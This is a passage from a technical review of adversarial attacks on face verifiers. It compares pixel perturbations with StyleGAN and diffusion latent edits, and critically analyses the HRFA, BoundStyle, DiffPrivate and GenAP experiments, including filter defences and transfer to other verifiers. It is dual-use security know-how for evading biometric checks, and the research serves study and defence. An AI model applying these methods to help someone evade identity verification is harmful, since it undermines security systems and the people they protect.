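$$0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1) + 3.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1) = (2, 2, -1.5, -1.5).$$

The result is a smoothed version of the sensitivity, in which each pixel takes the average value of its pair. Scaling both steps to length 1 allows a fair comparison of the attacks. The gain is then the rise in face distance per unit of pixel change. The last column of the table shows the gain when a filter averages each pair of pixels before the image reaches the verifier.

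| Attack | Direction of the step | Gain | Gain after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | (3, 1, −1, −2) | 3.87 | 3.23 |
| Latent | (2, 2, −1.5, −1.5) | 3.54 | 3.54 |

Without the filter, the pixel attack is stronger because it can use the differences within each pair. The filter removes those differences but leaves the latent step unchanged. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the gradient, and the pixel attack would then take the same step as the latent attack.

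The latent attack cannot exploit some weaknesses at all. If the sensitivity were (1, −1, 1, −1), the pixel attack would gain 2 per unit of change, but the latent attack would gain nothing because both numbers in the code change would be zero.

### What changes with a real generator

The two columns in the example have length 1 and are perpendicular, which is rarely true of a real generator. If the first column were twice as long, so that $z_1$ had twice the effect on brightness, the latent step would change the pixels in the direction (2.75, 2.75, −0.75, −0.75), and its gain would fall from 3.54 to 3.29. A real latent attack therefore favours changes that the generator responds to strongly, even when other pixel changes of the same size would be more effective.

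Real generators are also nonlinear. As a face turns, the edge of the nose moves across the image, so a single pixel may brighten and then darken again. A straight line in latent space becomes a curve in image space. The calculation above therefore holds only for short steps, so the attacks recompute the gradient after each one.

The most important difference is how little of a real network's sensitivity the generator can reproduce. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured this for networks trained to name the person in a photograph. They were studying attacks that reconstruct faces from a network's training data, which is a different meaning of "inversion" from the one used here. Their alignment score is

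$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\|P g\|}{\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and $Pg$ is the part of it that small changes to the code can produce. The score is 0.91 in the four-pixel example. Even a random direction has a score above zero, about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a code of $k$ numbers and an image of $d$ pixel values.

For a StyleGAN code of 512 numbers and images of 224 × 224 pixels, the chance level is 0.058, and the gradients scored only slightly higher. Peng and colleagues also used the Stable Diffusion decoder with images of 64 × 64 pixels, where two face networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18 and the chance level was about 0.14.

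The score is the ratio of the best latent gain to the best pixel gain. For small changes, a score of 0.06 means that a latent edit must change the pixels about 17 times as much as a pixel perturbation to have the same effect. This probably explains much of why latent edits are visible and pixel perturbations often are not. The exact factor may differ for verifiers, which compare embeddings instead of naming people. It may also be smaller in W+, where the longer code gives the attack more directions.

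A latent search can work even when the alignment score is low. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the network's confidence in the target person rose steadily while alignment stayed low. Training a network for higher alignment made it only slightly easier to attack. When the score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 77.9% to 80.8%. At a score of 0.406, the share fell to 69.7%, but the network had also become less accurate.

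### The image manifold

Researchers often describe these differences in terms of the image manifold. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and almost every point in that space is noise. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the manifold. Moving along the surface changes a face's expression or pose, while moving off it produces an image that no camera would record. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), a textbook that uses faces as its example, warns that machine-learning researchers use "manifold" more loosely than mathematicians do.

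In the four-pixel example, the manifold is the set of images whose pixels match within each pair. The latent attack stays on it. The pixel attack's step has a part along the manifold, (2, 2, −1.5, −1.5), and a part perpendicular to it, (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5).

An adversarial example is an altered image that fools the model. It is called on-manifold if it still lies on the manifold of realistic images, and off-manifold otherwise. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) adds the condition that an on-manifold example's original label must still be the most probable one for the altered image. A handwritten 5 that has turned into a 6 does not count, because a model that reads it as a 6 is right. For a verifier, the equivalent condition is that the edited face still shows the same person.

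### How pixel attacks leave the manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known one. It contained 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked letter classifiers with PGD and, for each adversarial image, searched for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface based on 50 similar images.

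This measurement shows that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not that they do so more than random noise would. Only six numbers control the position and shape of each letter, while the image has 784 pixels, so the formula for chance alignment gives a random direction a score of about 0.09. Random noise of length 1 would therefore also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, ending up about 0.996 from it.

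Stutz and colleagues also proved that the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold under one assumption: that the expected loss $L$ is constant on the manifold near the image $x$. Let $x'$ be a neighbouring point on the manifold. Both points have the same loss, so by the mean value theorem there is a point $\xi$ on the line between them where

$$0 = L(x') - L(x) = \nabla L(\xi) \cdot (x' - x).$$

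As $x'$ approaches $x$, the direction of $x' - x$ approaches a tangent to the manifold, and $\xi$ approaches $x$. The gradient at $x$ is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows it has to leave the manifold.

The assumption is reasonable for a classifier whose loss is close to zero on all realistic images, but it does not fit a face verifier well. In a dodging attack, the loss depends on the distance to another photograph of the same person, which changes with pose, age and lighting. If the assumption held exactly, the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent code would be zero, and a latent attack would have no direction to follow.

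*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a newer explanation of adversarial examples, which is that the images a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture has one nearby. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli generated such images from random noise. For small images with 3,072 pixel values, the generated images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of the same class varied in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those whose generated images varied in fewer dimensions were harder to fool.

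One of their experiments resembles face verification. CLIP, which embeds both images and text, accepted an image if the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a caption's was at least 0.6. The accepted images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. A caption of random letters gave much the same result. If face verifiers behave similarly, a pixel attack could match almost any target with an image very close to the original photograph. Most of these images would not be faces, so a latent search could not reach them.

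*GeoDetect* (2026) found that pixel attacks moved CLIP embeddings further into directions that are rare for ordinary images. This result does not measure how far the images themselves moved from the image manifold.

### On-manifold errors and ordinary test errors

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They trained a separate decoder for each class and ran PGD on the latent codes. This attack succeeded less easily than PGD on pixels, and its changes had a clear meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

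They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared the attacks with each classifier's test error. Classifiers with lower test error were also harder to fool on the manifold, but the success rate of pixel attacks barely depended on test error. They argue that an on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared in the test set, so it is an ordinary mistake that the attacker has searched for. An off-manifold example would never appear there, so test accuracy gives no information about it.

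The relationship was strong for the letters and handwritten characters but weaker for pictures of clothing. Stutz and colleagues also found it on CelebA, with classifiers that labelled small portraits as male or female. However, their decoders modelled faces poorly and most of the adversarial portraits were not very realistic, so the CelebA result is weak evidence about edits made with StyleGAN.

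Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, repeated the test with an exactly known manifold and far more data. Their classifier, trained on 66 million images to decide whether a drawn curve crossed itself, was right 98.75% of the time. They attacked the images' latent codes with nine budgets and recomputed the correct answer after each edit. Accuracy fell only to 94.8% with the most effective budget, whereas a pixel attack that was very hard to see reduced it to 12.86%.

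Most of the remaining mistakes on the manifold were hard cases, such as curves that only just crossed. Larger latent edits were not always more effective, because a large edit could make a curve easier to classify. These results support the account of Stutz and colleagues, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The same classifier was only 89.35% accurate when trained on about 33,000 images, and no face dataset comes with an exact procedure for generating every possible face.

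Results on ordinary image datasets are less clear. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared PGD on pixels with PGD on the latent codes of image generators. They tested both normally trained classifiers and classifiers trained on images altered by pixel attacks. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

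| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | With pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | With pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | With pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

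Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger against both normally trained classifiers and those trained with pixel attacks. For normal training, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10. The results are much clearer for classifiers trained with pixel attacks, which resisted pixel attacks better but remained highly vulnerable to latent ones.

The attacks are also hard to compare because their budgets differ. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets to keep the images looking good, but these budgets allowed much larger pixel changes than the pixel attack's budget did. This may be why latent attacks did so much more damage here than in the experiment with curves.

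Another test compared two pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed the pixels by the same amount. One was restricted to the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. A normally trained classifier was right 12% of the time under the first attack and 22% under the second. Changes that resemble natural variation reduced accuracy more, which is evidence against the idea that leaving the manifold is always the easiest way to fool a model.

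Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training with pixel attacks might not help against latent ones. They assume Gaussian data and a linear generator. Their loss measures how unlikely an image is, so a step of length $s$ away from the average image in a direction with variance $\lambda$ adds $s^2/(2\lambda)$. A step of length 1 adds 0.125 if the variance is 4, and 50 if it is 0.01. Pixel attacks therefore concentrate on directions in which the data hardly vary, and training on them mostly teaches the model about those directions. Latent edits use directions with high variance and still raise the loss. However, the argument is partly circular, because this loss penalises unusual images whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.

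If the link with ordinary errors also holds for faces, a more accurate verifier should resist latent edits better, but not necessarily pixel perturbations. The seven verifiers that Shapira and colleagues attacked are a poor test of this. Each accepted at least 99% of the unaltered same-person pairs from LFW, so their ordinary error rates were almost the same.

### Why a generator only approximates the manifold

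A latent edit produces an image that the generator can make, but the set of such images is not the same as the set of all realistic faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) calls these sets the "generator manifold" and the "data manifold", and notes that an attacker can only hope they are similar.

The generator manifold does not include some real faces, particularly those unlike the training portraits. When a photograph lies off this manifold, inversion finds a nearby point on it, and pivotal tuning moves the manifold closer to the photograph.

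The generator manifold also contains unrealistic images. Stutz and colleagues found that their trained decoders produced some distorted letters. The problem is greater in W+, where a code may not produce a face at all, so a long edit can leave the manifold of faces. Kindermans and Staats regard such inaccuracy as the main practical obstacle to manifold-based defences, because an accurate manifold is extremely difficult to learn.

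Whether an attack makes natural changes is therefore something to measure in its images. The use of a generator does not guarantee it.

### The frequencies of BoundStyle's changes

Shapira and colleagues measured the spatial frequencies of the changes made by two attacks, BoundStyle with the StyleGAN3 generator and the diffusion-based DiffPrivate. They subtracted each clean LFW image from its altered version and decomposed the difference into waves with a Fourier transform. The frequency radius $r$ of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the image. Broad changes, such as a shadow over one cheek, consist mostly of low frequencies, while pixel noise is spread across all frequencies.

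More than 90% of the energy (the squared strength of the waves) in BoundStyle's changes lay within a radius of about 15. For DiffPrivate, the same share lay within a radius of about 30. In an image 112 pixels wide, a wave with a radius of 15 repeats about every 7.5 pixels, and one with a radius of 30 about every 3.7 pixels. BoundStyle's changes are therefore coarser, like the latent step in the four-pixel example, which was a smoothed version of the pixel step.

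Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise and that BoundStyle works through visible changes to the face. The frequencies alone do not establish this, because a small share of the energy can cause much of the attack's effect. If the alignment scores from Peng and colleagues also held for verifiers, fine noise in the best direction would be about 17 times as effective per unit of length as the best latent edit. The remaining 10% of the energy could then have more effect than the other 90%. This is less likely for BoundStyle because StyleGAN cannot produce such noise freely, but tests that filter out fine detail give more direct evidence.

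Inversion error also complicates the comparison, because some of the high-frequency energy may come from detail the generator failed to reproduce rather than from the attack.

### The main directions of BoundStyle's edits

To learn which facial features BoundStyle changes, Shapira and colleagues collected the edits it made against one verifier, ResNet, on LFW at the largest budget, β = 3. They used principal component analysis to find the latent directions along which these edits varied most, then examined the five faces whose edits pointed most strongly along each direction.

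| Direction | Visible change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Older appearance, with thinning hair and beard growth |
| 2 | Different lighting and nose shape |
| 3 | Younger appearance, with smoother skin and softer features |
| 4 | Different head pose |
| 5 | Slightly different face width |

Ageing, lighting and pose also make ordinary photographs of the same person harder to match, which fits the idea that on-manifold attacks search for ordinary errors. But nose shape and face width are normally stable in adults and help distinguish one person from another. Some edits to these features may have moved the face towards a different identity, particularly at the largest budget.

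The researchers based their descriptions on inspecting a few example faces by eye. Almost any edit in StyleGAN's latent space looks like a change to a face, so recognisable features do not prove that those features caused the verifier to reject the pair. A stronger test would apply each direction separately to new faces and compare the rise in embedding distance with the rise from random edits of the same length.

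## Controlled experiments with full access to the verifier

In the four-pixel example, a smoothing filter weakened the pixel attack but not the latent one. Ye and colleagues tested the same idea on faces in 2020 with HRFA. They altered 3,000 CelebA-HQ portraits through StyleGAN, using FaceNet's weights and gradients, and ran PGD against FaceNet as a baseline. They then filtered the altered images and counted how often FaceNet rejected one as a match for the original portrait, at a threshold of 1.1.

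The experiments tested three filters. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Pixel deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones and then smooths the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

| Measure | HRFA | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original | 0.757 | 0.465 |
| Rejected after a mean filter | 93.97% | 6.34% |
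| Rejected after pixel deflection | 58.20% | 12.60% |
| Rejected after JPEG compression | 99.57% | 94.93% |

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch. *DiffAttack* gives it as a product of three terms, which compare the patches' luminance $l$ (average brightness), contrast $c$ and structure $s$ (whether light and dark fall in the same places):

$$\text{SSIM} = l \times c \times s.$$

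The general formula also has an exponent on each term, usually 1. Identical images score 1. Suppose the pixel values in a patch have a standard deviation of 20 steps, and an attack adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 30. The average brightness stays the same, but the contrast term falls to 0.85 and the structure term to 0.55, so the score is about 0.47, which is close to PGD's average.

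HRFA did better on every measure. With 3,000 images, the margin of error on each rejection rate is less than two percentage points, so chance does not explain the differences. The gap was widest after the mean filter and almost disappeared after JPEG compression.

Le and Carlsson found a similar pattern in *DiffPrivate*, where they also attacked CelebA-HQ portraits with full access to the verifier. PGD's success rate was 0% after a Gaussian blur but 72% after JPEG compression. StyleAdv, their StyleGAN attack, had success rates of 80% after the blur and 78% after compression.

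### Weaknesses in the HRFA experiment

Ye and colleagues' table has no success rates for unfiltered images, so the effect of each filter is uncertain. JPEG compression probably doesn't strengthen an attack. If it doesn't, HRFA fooled FaceNet on at least 99.57% of the unfiltered images, and PGD fooled it on at least 94.93%. In that case, pixel deflection undid HRFA on about 41% of the portraits, so latent edits can also be vulnerable to filters.

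A filter can also make FaceNet reject a pair by damaging the image. The usual control would be to filter the unaltered portraits. The PGD results partly replace this control. FaceNet accepted about 94% of the PGD images after the mean filter, so the filter alone probably caused few of the rejections in HRFA's 93.97%.

The PGD baseline is a poor standard for image quality. Its images are visibly distorted, and Ye and colleagues give its step size but not its limit ε. In the example patch above, changing every pixel by 8 steps, up or down at random, would give an SSIM of about 0.93, and the same change would lower the score more on smooth skin. HRFA's higher SSIM therefore shows only that its images were closer to the originals than those of one unusually strong pixel attack. However, the strength of that attack rules out small changes as the reason PGD failed after the mean filter.

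The PGD attacker also did not plan for the filters. An attacker who expected a mean filter could have included it in the gradient computation, as in the four-pixel example. The 6.34% figure does not measure how well that attack would work.

Image resizing may have made PGD look even more fragile. The versions of FaceNet that Schroff and colleagues tested took images between 96 and 224 pixels wide, far smaller than a CelebA-HQ portrait. Some resizing methods compute each new pixel from only a few of the original ones. With such a method, PGD would change only those original pixels, and a mean filter would blend them with their unchanged neighbours.

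The choice of comparison image also matters. HRFA had to make FaceNet reject an altered portrait as a match for its own original. In one respect, this is harder than avoiding a match with a different photograph of the same person, because the face distance starts near zero and has to rise by about 1.1. Two different photographs might already be 0.7 apart, which leaves only 0.4. But a phone or border gate compares a new photograph with an older one, and an edit that increases the distance from one photograph does not always increase the distance from another.

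The threshold of 1.1 appears in the FaceNet paper, in the caption to a figure with a few example pairs. The best threshold on LFW was 1.242, and HRFA's success rates would be the same or lower at that threshold. Still, 1.1 is a reasonable choice. Le and Carlsson measured FaceNet's false acceptance rate at several thresholds, expressed as angles between embeddings. Converted to squared distance, their thresholds are about 1.01 for a rate of 0.1% and 1.23 for 1%. If Ye and colleagues' copy of FaceNet behaved similarly, it would accept between 0.1% and 1% of different-person pairs at a threshold of 1.1.

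All of these results come from one verifier, which may have been trained on the test photographs. *Generate High-Resolution Adversarial Samples by Identifying Effective Features* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the attack, which used a FaceNet trained on CelebA, the collection from which CelebA-HQ was made, and a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ itself. If HRFA used the same networks, both may have been trained on the test portraits. This could make the inversions unusually accurate and FaceNet better at recognising these particular people.

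### Undoing part of the edit

HRFA's success rates do not separate inversion error from the effect of the edit, but the earlier version of the attack gives some evidence about inversion error. Chen and colleagues searched all 18 × 512 numbers of a StyleGAN code and learned a weight for each number's edit. They then cancelled the edits with the smallest weights and gradually restored them.

When Chen and colleagues cancelled all the edits, the generator produced the plain reconstruction. They appear to have compared the other images with this reconstruction instead of the photograph, which rules out inversion error as the cause of a rejection. FaceNet stopped matching the faces after the researchers restored only a small share of the edits. This supports the view that latent edits alone can change the decision, although the researchers illustrate it with only a few faces.

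The largest weights were in layers just below the finest ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that these layers are the most effective to attack, because finer layers barely affect FaceNet and coarser ones distort the face too much. But their algorithm adjusts the weights only to reduce the pixel difference from the original, so a large weight mainly shows that an edit changed the pixels little, not that it strongly affected FaceNet.

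The 2020 experiments show that a search over StyleGAN codes, combined with any inversion error, can make FaceNet reject nearly all of a large set of portraits. The resulting changes also survive a mean filter much better than PGD changes that were not designed to withstand it. The experiments do not establish whether latent attacks preserve a face better than moderate pixel attacks, or whether the results apply to other verifiers.

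### BoundStyle against seven verifiers

The BoundStyle study, published in September 2026, avoids several of these problems. Shapira and colleagues attacked seven verifiers and always compared the edited face with a different photograph of the same person. They used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, another collection of celebrity photographs. To exclude people who appear in the verifiers' training data, they removed any image that at least one verifier scored as too similar to a training image.

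| Design choice | HRFA | BoundStyle study |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | FaceNet | Seven |
| Test images | 3,000 portraits | 372 pairs |
| Comparison image | The unaltered original | Another photograph of the person |
| Threshold | 1.1 for FaceNet | Separate for each verifier, at 1% false acceptances |
| Limit on the edit | None | Maximum length β |
| Other attack tested | PGD | DiffPrivate |

The seven verifiers use only five underlying networks, four convolutional and one a vision transformer (SwinT). ArcFace and MagFace use the same network as MobileFace, one of the convolutional verifiers, but with a different training method. The starting weights came from one public toolbox, FaceX-Zoo, so the results are weaker evidence about verifiers trained on other data.

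Shapira and colleagues set each verifier's threshold on the full LFW test so that it accepted 1% of different-person pairs. *DiffAttack* uses the same rate. This rate is lenient for a security system, which makes dodging harder. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit in NIST's guidance, the verifiers would reject more edited faces but also more unaltered ones.

LFW has only 3,000 different-person pairs, too few to reliably set a threshold for very low false acceptance rates. A 1% rate corresponds to 30 false acceptances, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to less than one. When Le and Carlsson aimed for 1 in 100,000 on this test, their actual rates were one or two in 3,000 pairs.

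The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of same-person pairs that a verifier still accepts after the attack edits one image. The table gives the average over the seven verifiers, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Edit budget β | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.2% (99.1–99.5) | 99.0% (97.4–100) |
| 1 | 93.1% (90.3–94.9) | 81.3% (75.6–85.3) |
| 1.5 | 86.0% (83.3–88.9) | 72.6% (67.3–80.8) |
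| 2 | 74.1% (69.4–78.7) | 59.7% (52.6–65.4) |
| 3 | 45.8% (39.5–52.6) | 37.1% (32.0–45.5) |

Accuracy fell for every verifier with each increase in the budget. On LFW, it fell by 19 percentage points when the budget rose from 1 to 2 and by another 28 when it rose from 2 to 3. One would expect this if most pairs start well inside the threshold and small edits change the decision only for pairs already close to it. The larger drop on VGG-Face at a budget of 1 suggests that more of its pairs start near the threshold, which Shapira and colleagues set using LFW.

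HRFA succeeded almost every time, whereas BoundStyle often failed: even at its largest budget, the verifiers still accepted almost half of the LFW pairs. This difference does not show that BoundStyle is a weaker attack or that newer verifiers are more robust, because HRFA had no maximum edit length and could keep changing a face until the distance reached 1.6.

Against ResNet at a budget of 3, the search reduced robust accuracy on LFW to 51.2% after three steps, 47.4% after ten and 39.5% after thirty. Once inversion has supplied the starting code, an attacker with gradients therefore needs only a few steps to reduce accuracy by almost half.

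### Separating the edit from inversion error

Shapira and colleagues report the accuracy for unaltered photographs but not for unedited reconstructions, the control described earlier. Their results at the smallest budget, 1, are a rough substitute. The search tries to make each face match less well than its reconstruction, so if it succeeds, the verifiers should reject at least as many faces at this budget as they would unedited reconstructions.

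On LFW, average accuracy fell by about 6 points between the unaltered photographs and a budget of 1, so inversion error can account for at most about 6 of the 53 points lost at a budget of 3. The edits must account for the rest, at least about 47 points. On VGG-Face, inversion error can account for at most 18 of the 62 points lost, which leaves at least 44 for the edits. The limits on inversion error would be slightly too low if the search sometimes made a face match better by accident. These results are still much stronger evidence than HRFA's that latent edits cause rejections.

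### Comparing BoundStyle with DiffPrivate

Shapira and colleagues ran the same tests with DiffPrivate, the attack based on Stable Diffusion. They capped the edit length and allowed up to 70 steps. The table again shows average robust accuracy over the seven verifiers.

| Maximum edit length | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 31.8% |
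| 5 | 43.7% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 35.4% | 16.3% |

At their largest budgets, DiffPrivate reduced accuracy to 35% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face, while BoundStyle reduced it to 46% and 37%. At an edit length of 3, BoundStyle reduced accuracy more on both datasets. Neither comparison shows which attack is stronger, because edit lengths in the two latent spaces are not on the same scale.

The length of an edit depends on how a generator scales its codes. Suppose an engineer doubled every number in StyleGAN3's codes and halved the weights applied to them. The generator would produce the same faces, but every edit would be twice as long. BoundStyle's budget of 3 would become 6, and the attack would look weaker in a comparison by edit length.

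A fairer comparison would match the attacks by how much they visibly change a face. In the researchers' user study, people recognised the person about equally often at BoundStyle's budget of 2 and DiffPrivate's budget of 6 (48% and 47%). At these settings, the verifiers accepted 74% of BoundStyle's LFW pairs and 35% of DiffPrivate's; on VGG-Face, the figures were 60% and 16%. DiffPrivate therefore fooled the verifiers much more often for a similar loss of human recognition.

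Two differences between the methods complicate this result. DiffPrivate stops as soon as it fools the verifier, so many of its edits may be shorter than the limit, while BoundStyle runs for a fixed 30 steps. DiffPrivate's images also seem to contain noise that people can't see but that can mislead a verifier. This noise is an advantage if the aim is to fool a verifier while preserving the face, but it makes the results harder to interpret if the aim is to learn how verifiers respond to visible changes in a face.

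The limited version of DiffPrivate also did worse than the original, which was tested under easier conditions in several respects. Le and Carlsson reported success rates at or near 100% with full access to the verifier. They allowed up to 250 steps with no maximum edit length, and set the thresholds at 0.1% false acceptances, which makes dodging easier. Their verifiers were also less accurate, getting between 92.9% and 94.2% of LFW pairs right, although Schroff and colleagues had reported 99.63% for FaceNet.

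### Running time

In 100 runs of each attack on the same type of graphics processor, BoundStyle averaged 8.3 seconds per image and DiffPrivate averaged 79.1 seconds, about 9.5 times as long.

BoundStyle's time of 8.3 seconds appears to leave out most of the inversion. The nine days spent preparing the training set work out at roughly 15 seconds per pair, which is longer than BoundStyle's entire time. Adding this gives about 23 seconds for a new photograph. If DiffPrivate's 79 seconds already include its own inversion, BoundStyle's advantage falls from 9.5 times to about 3.4 times. The estimate is rough because the researchers prepared the training set on a different processor model. The original comparison is more relevant for repeated attacks on the same photograph, because the attacker has to invert it only once.

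Shapira and colleagues also gave each attack six seconds per image against ResNet on LFW. They removed DiffPrivate's limits on edit length and number of steps.

| Attack in six seconds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiffPrivate, no maximum length | 98.6% |
| BoundStyle, budget 1.5 | 85.2% |
| BoundStyle, budget 2 | 75.0% |
| BoundStyle, budget 3 | 50.9% |

This test shows that DiffPrivate is of little use within six seconds, but that limit was probably too short for it. DiffPrivate takes 79 seconds to run up to 70 steps, so it could complete only about five. In a separate test with a maximum length of 5, robust accuracy was 98.15% after ten steps and 41.67% after 70. A limit of 30 or 60 seconds would have been more informative.

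At a budget of 3, ResNet's robust accuracy against BoundStyle was 50.9% in this test and 39.5% in the main experiment. The gap is puzzling because Shapira and colleagues say that six seconds allowed about 30 steps, the same number as in the main experiment. The 50.9% figure is closer to the accuracy after three or five steps. The attack may have completed fewer steps than they estimated, or its random starting edits may have made a large difference.

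### What 372 pairs can show

Each LFW pair accounts for almost half a percentage point of accuracy. An accuracy of 99.1% means that the verifier accepted 214 of 216 pairs, and 99.5% means that it accepted 215. On VGG-Face, each pair accounts for 0.64 points.

Shapira and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They resampled the pairs at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy each time. They reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. For ResNet at a budget of 3, the range was 32.9% to 46.2% on LFW and 27.6% to 42.3% on VGG-Face.

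These ranges are narrow enough to confirm the main effect. For all seven verifiers on both datasets, the range at a budget of 2 does not overlap the range at a budget of 3. On LFW, six of the seven also show a clear drop between 1.5 and 2. The effect of smaller steps is less certain, particularly on VGG-Face, where the ranges at 1 and 1.5 overlap for every verifier. Overlapping ranges do not prove that two budgets are equally effective, however. Because the researchers attacked the same pairs at every budget, counting the pairs whose result changed would be a more sensitive test.

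The samples are too small to rank most of the verifiers. SwinT had the highest accuracy at the largest budget on both datasets, but MagFace was first on LFW and last on VGG-Face at a budget of 1.5. Averaging over seven verifiers does not solve the problem, because all seven were tested on the same 216 pairs. If those pairs were unusually easy or hard, the average would be skewed too.

The bootstrap is also misleading when a verifier makes no mistakes. Three verifiers accepted all 156 unaltered VGG-Face pairs, and their reported range is 100% to 100%, because every new sample drawn from perfect results is also perfect. A standard rule for this situation, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives a possible error rate of up to about 1.9%.

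A sample of this size also cannot show whether the attack works better on some groups than on others. If 20 of the pairs showed people over 60 and the verifier accepted half of them, the margin of error would be about ±22 percentage points. Testing more pairs would narrow the margin, but Shapira and colleagues already needed roughly one processor-day per verifier to run all the attacks.

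## Transfer experiments and tests on commercial services

An attacker without access to a verifier can make an adversarial image using a surrogate verifier and hope that it transfers. This works only if the two verifiers respond similarly to the same change. All verifiers learn from photographs of faces, so they probably respond alike to a wider nose or heavier eyebrows. Their responses to fine noise may differ more, because training on photographs does little to make those responses similar.

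The four-pixel generator from the theory section illustrates this. The verifier in that example, A, had the sensitivity (3, 1, −1, −2). Suppose a second verifier, B, has the sensitivity (1, 3, −2, −1). A and B have the same average sensitivity over each pair of pixels, but different sensitivities to the individual pixels. The attacker can compute gradients only for A.

| Attack made against A | Gain on A | Gain on B |
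|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3.87 | 2.58 |
| Latent | 3.54 | 3.54 |

The pixel attack loses a third of its effect on B because it relies partly on differences between neighbouring pixels that B weights in the opposite direction, while the latent attack loses none. However, the example assumes that the two verifiers respond identically to every change the generator can make, and only experiments can show how closely real verifiers fit this assumption.

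### GenAP: a generated patch around the eyes

The most direct test comes from Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. (A different Xiao led the comparison of attacks on image classifiers described earlier.) Their attack, GenAP, changes only a region shaped like an eyeglass frame. If $x_s$ is the attacker's photograph, $G(w)$ a generated face and $M$ a mask that is 1 inside the frame and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

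$$x = (1 - M) \odot x_s + M \odot G(w).$$

GenAP starts its search from a random code. At each of 100 steps, the generator produces a whole face, the mask cuts out the eyeglass region, and the surrogate compares the combined image with a reference photograph. The search then changes the code to raise the face distance for dodging or lower it for impersonation. GenAP needs no inversion, so inversion error cannot explain its results. It also does not limit how much the eyeglass region may change.

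Xiao and colleagues compared GenAP with pixel patches, which fill the same region with freely chosen pixel values. The pixel patches showed signs of overfitting to the surrogate. In an impersonation test on 200 LFW pairs, their transfer improved as the limit ε on each pixel value rose to about 40 steps out of 255, then worsened as the limit rose further. A larger limit gave the search more ways to fool the surrogate, but many of them did not work on other verifiers.

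Transfer also depended on where the pixel search started. On CelebA-HQ, patches optimized against ArcFace had a 36.75% impersonation success rate on CosFace, another common verifier, when the search started from the attacker's own eye region, and 49.75% when it started from the target's. The first search had therefore missed patches that transferred better.

The main experiments used ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, each with the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on LFW. For each dataset, Xiao and colleagues used 400 same-person pairs for dodging and 400 different-person pairs for impersonation. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The generator was StyleGAN2, and the search covered W+ and the noise grids.

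#### Dodging

The table gives dodging success on CelebA-HQ when the attacker makes the image using one verifier and submits it to another. The pixel column shows the better of two pixel methods in each case.

| Surrogate → target | Pixel patch | GenAP |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → CosFace | 29.75% | 61.00% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 70.50% | 93.75% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 4.75% | 53.75% |
| CosFace → FaceNet | 69.50% | 95.50% |
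| FaceNet → ArcFace | 2.50% | 35.75% |
| FaceNet → CosFace | 21.00% | 34.75% |

GenAP did better in all six cases, and in all six on LFW. Both methods fooled their own surrogates almost every time, so GenAP did better because its images transferred better.

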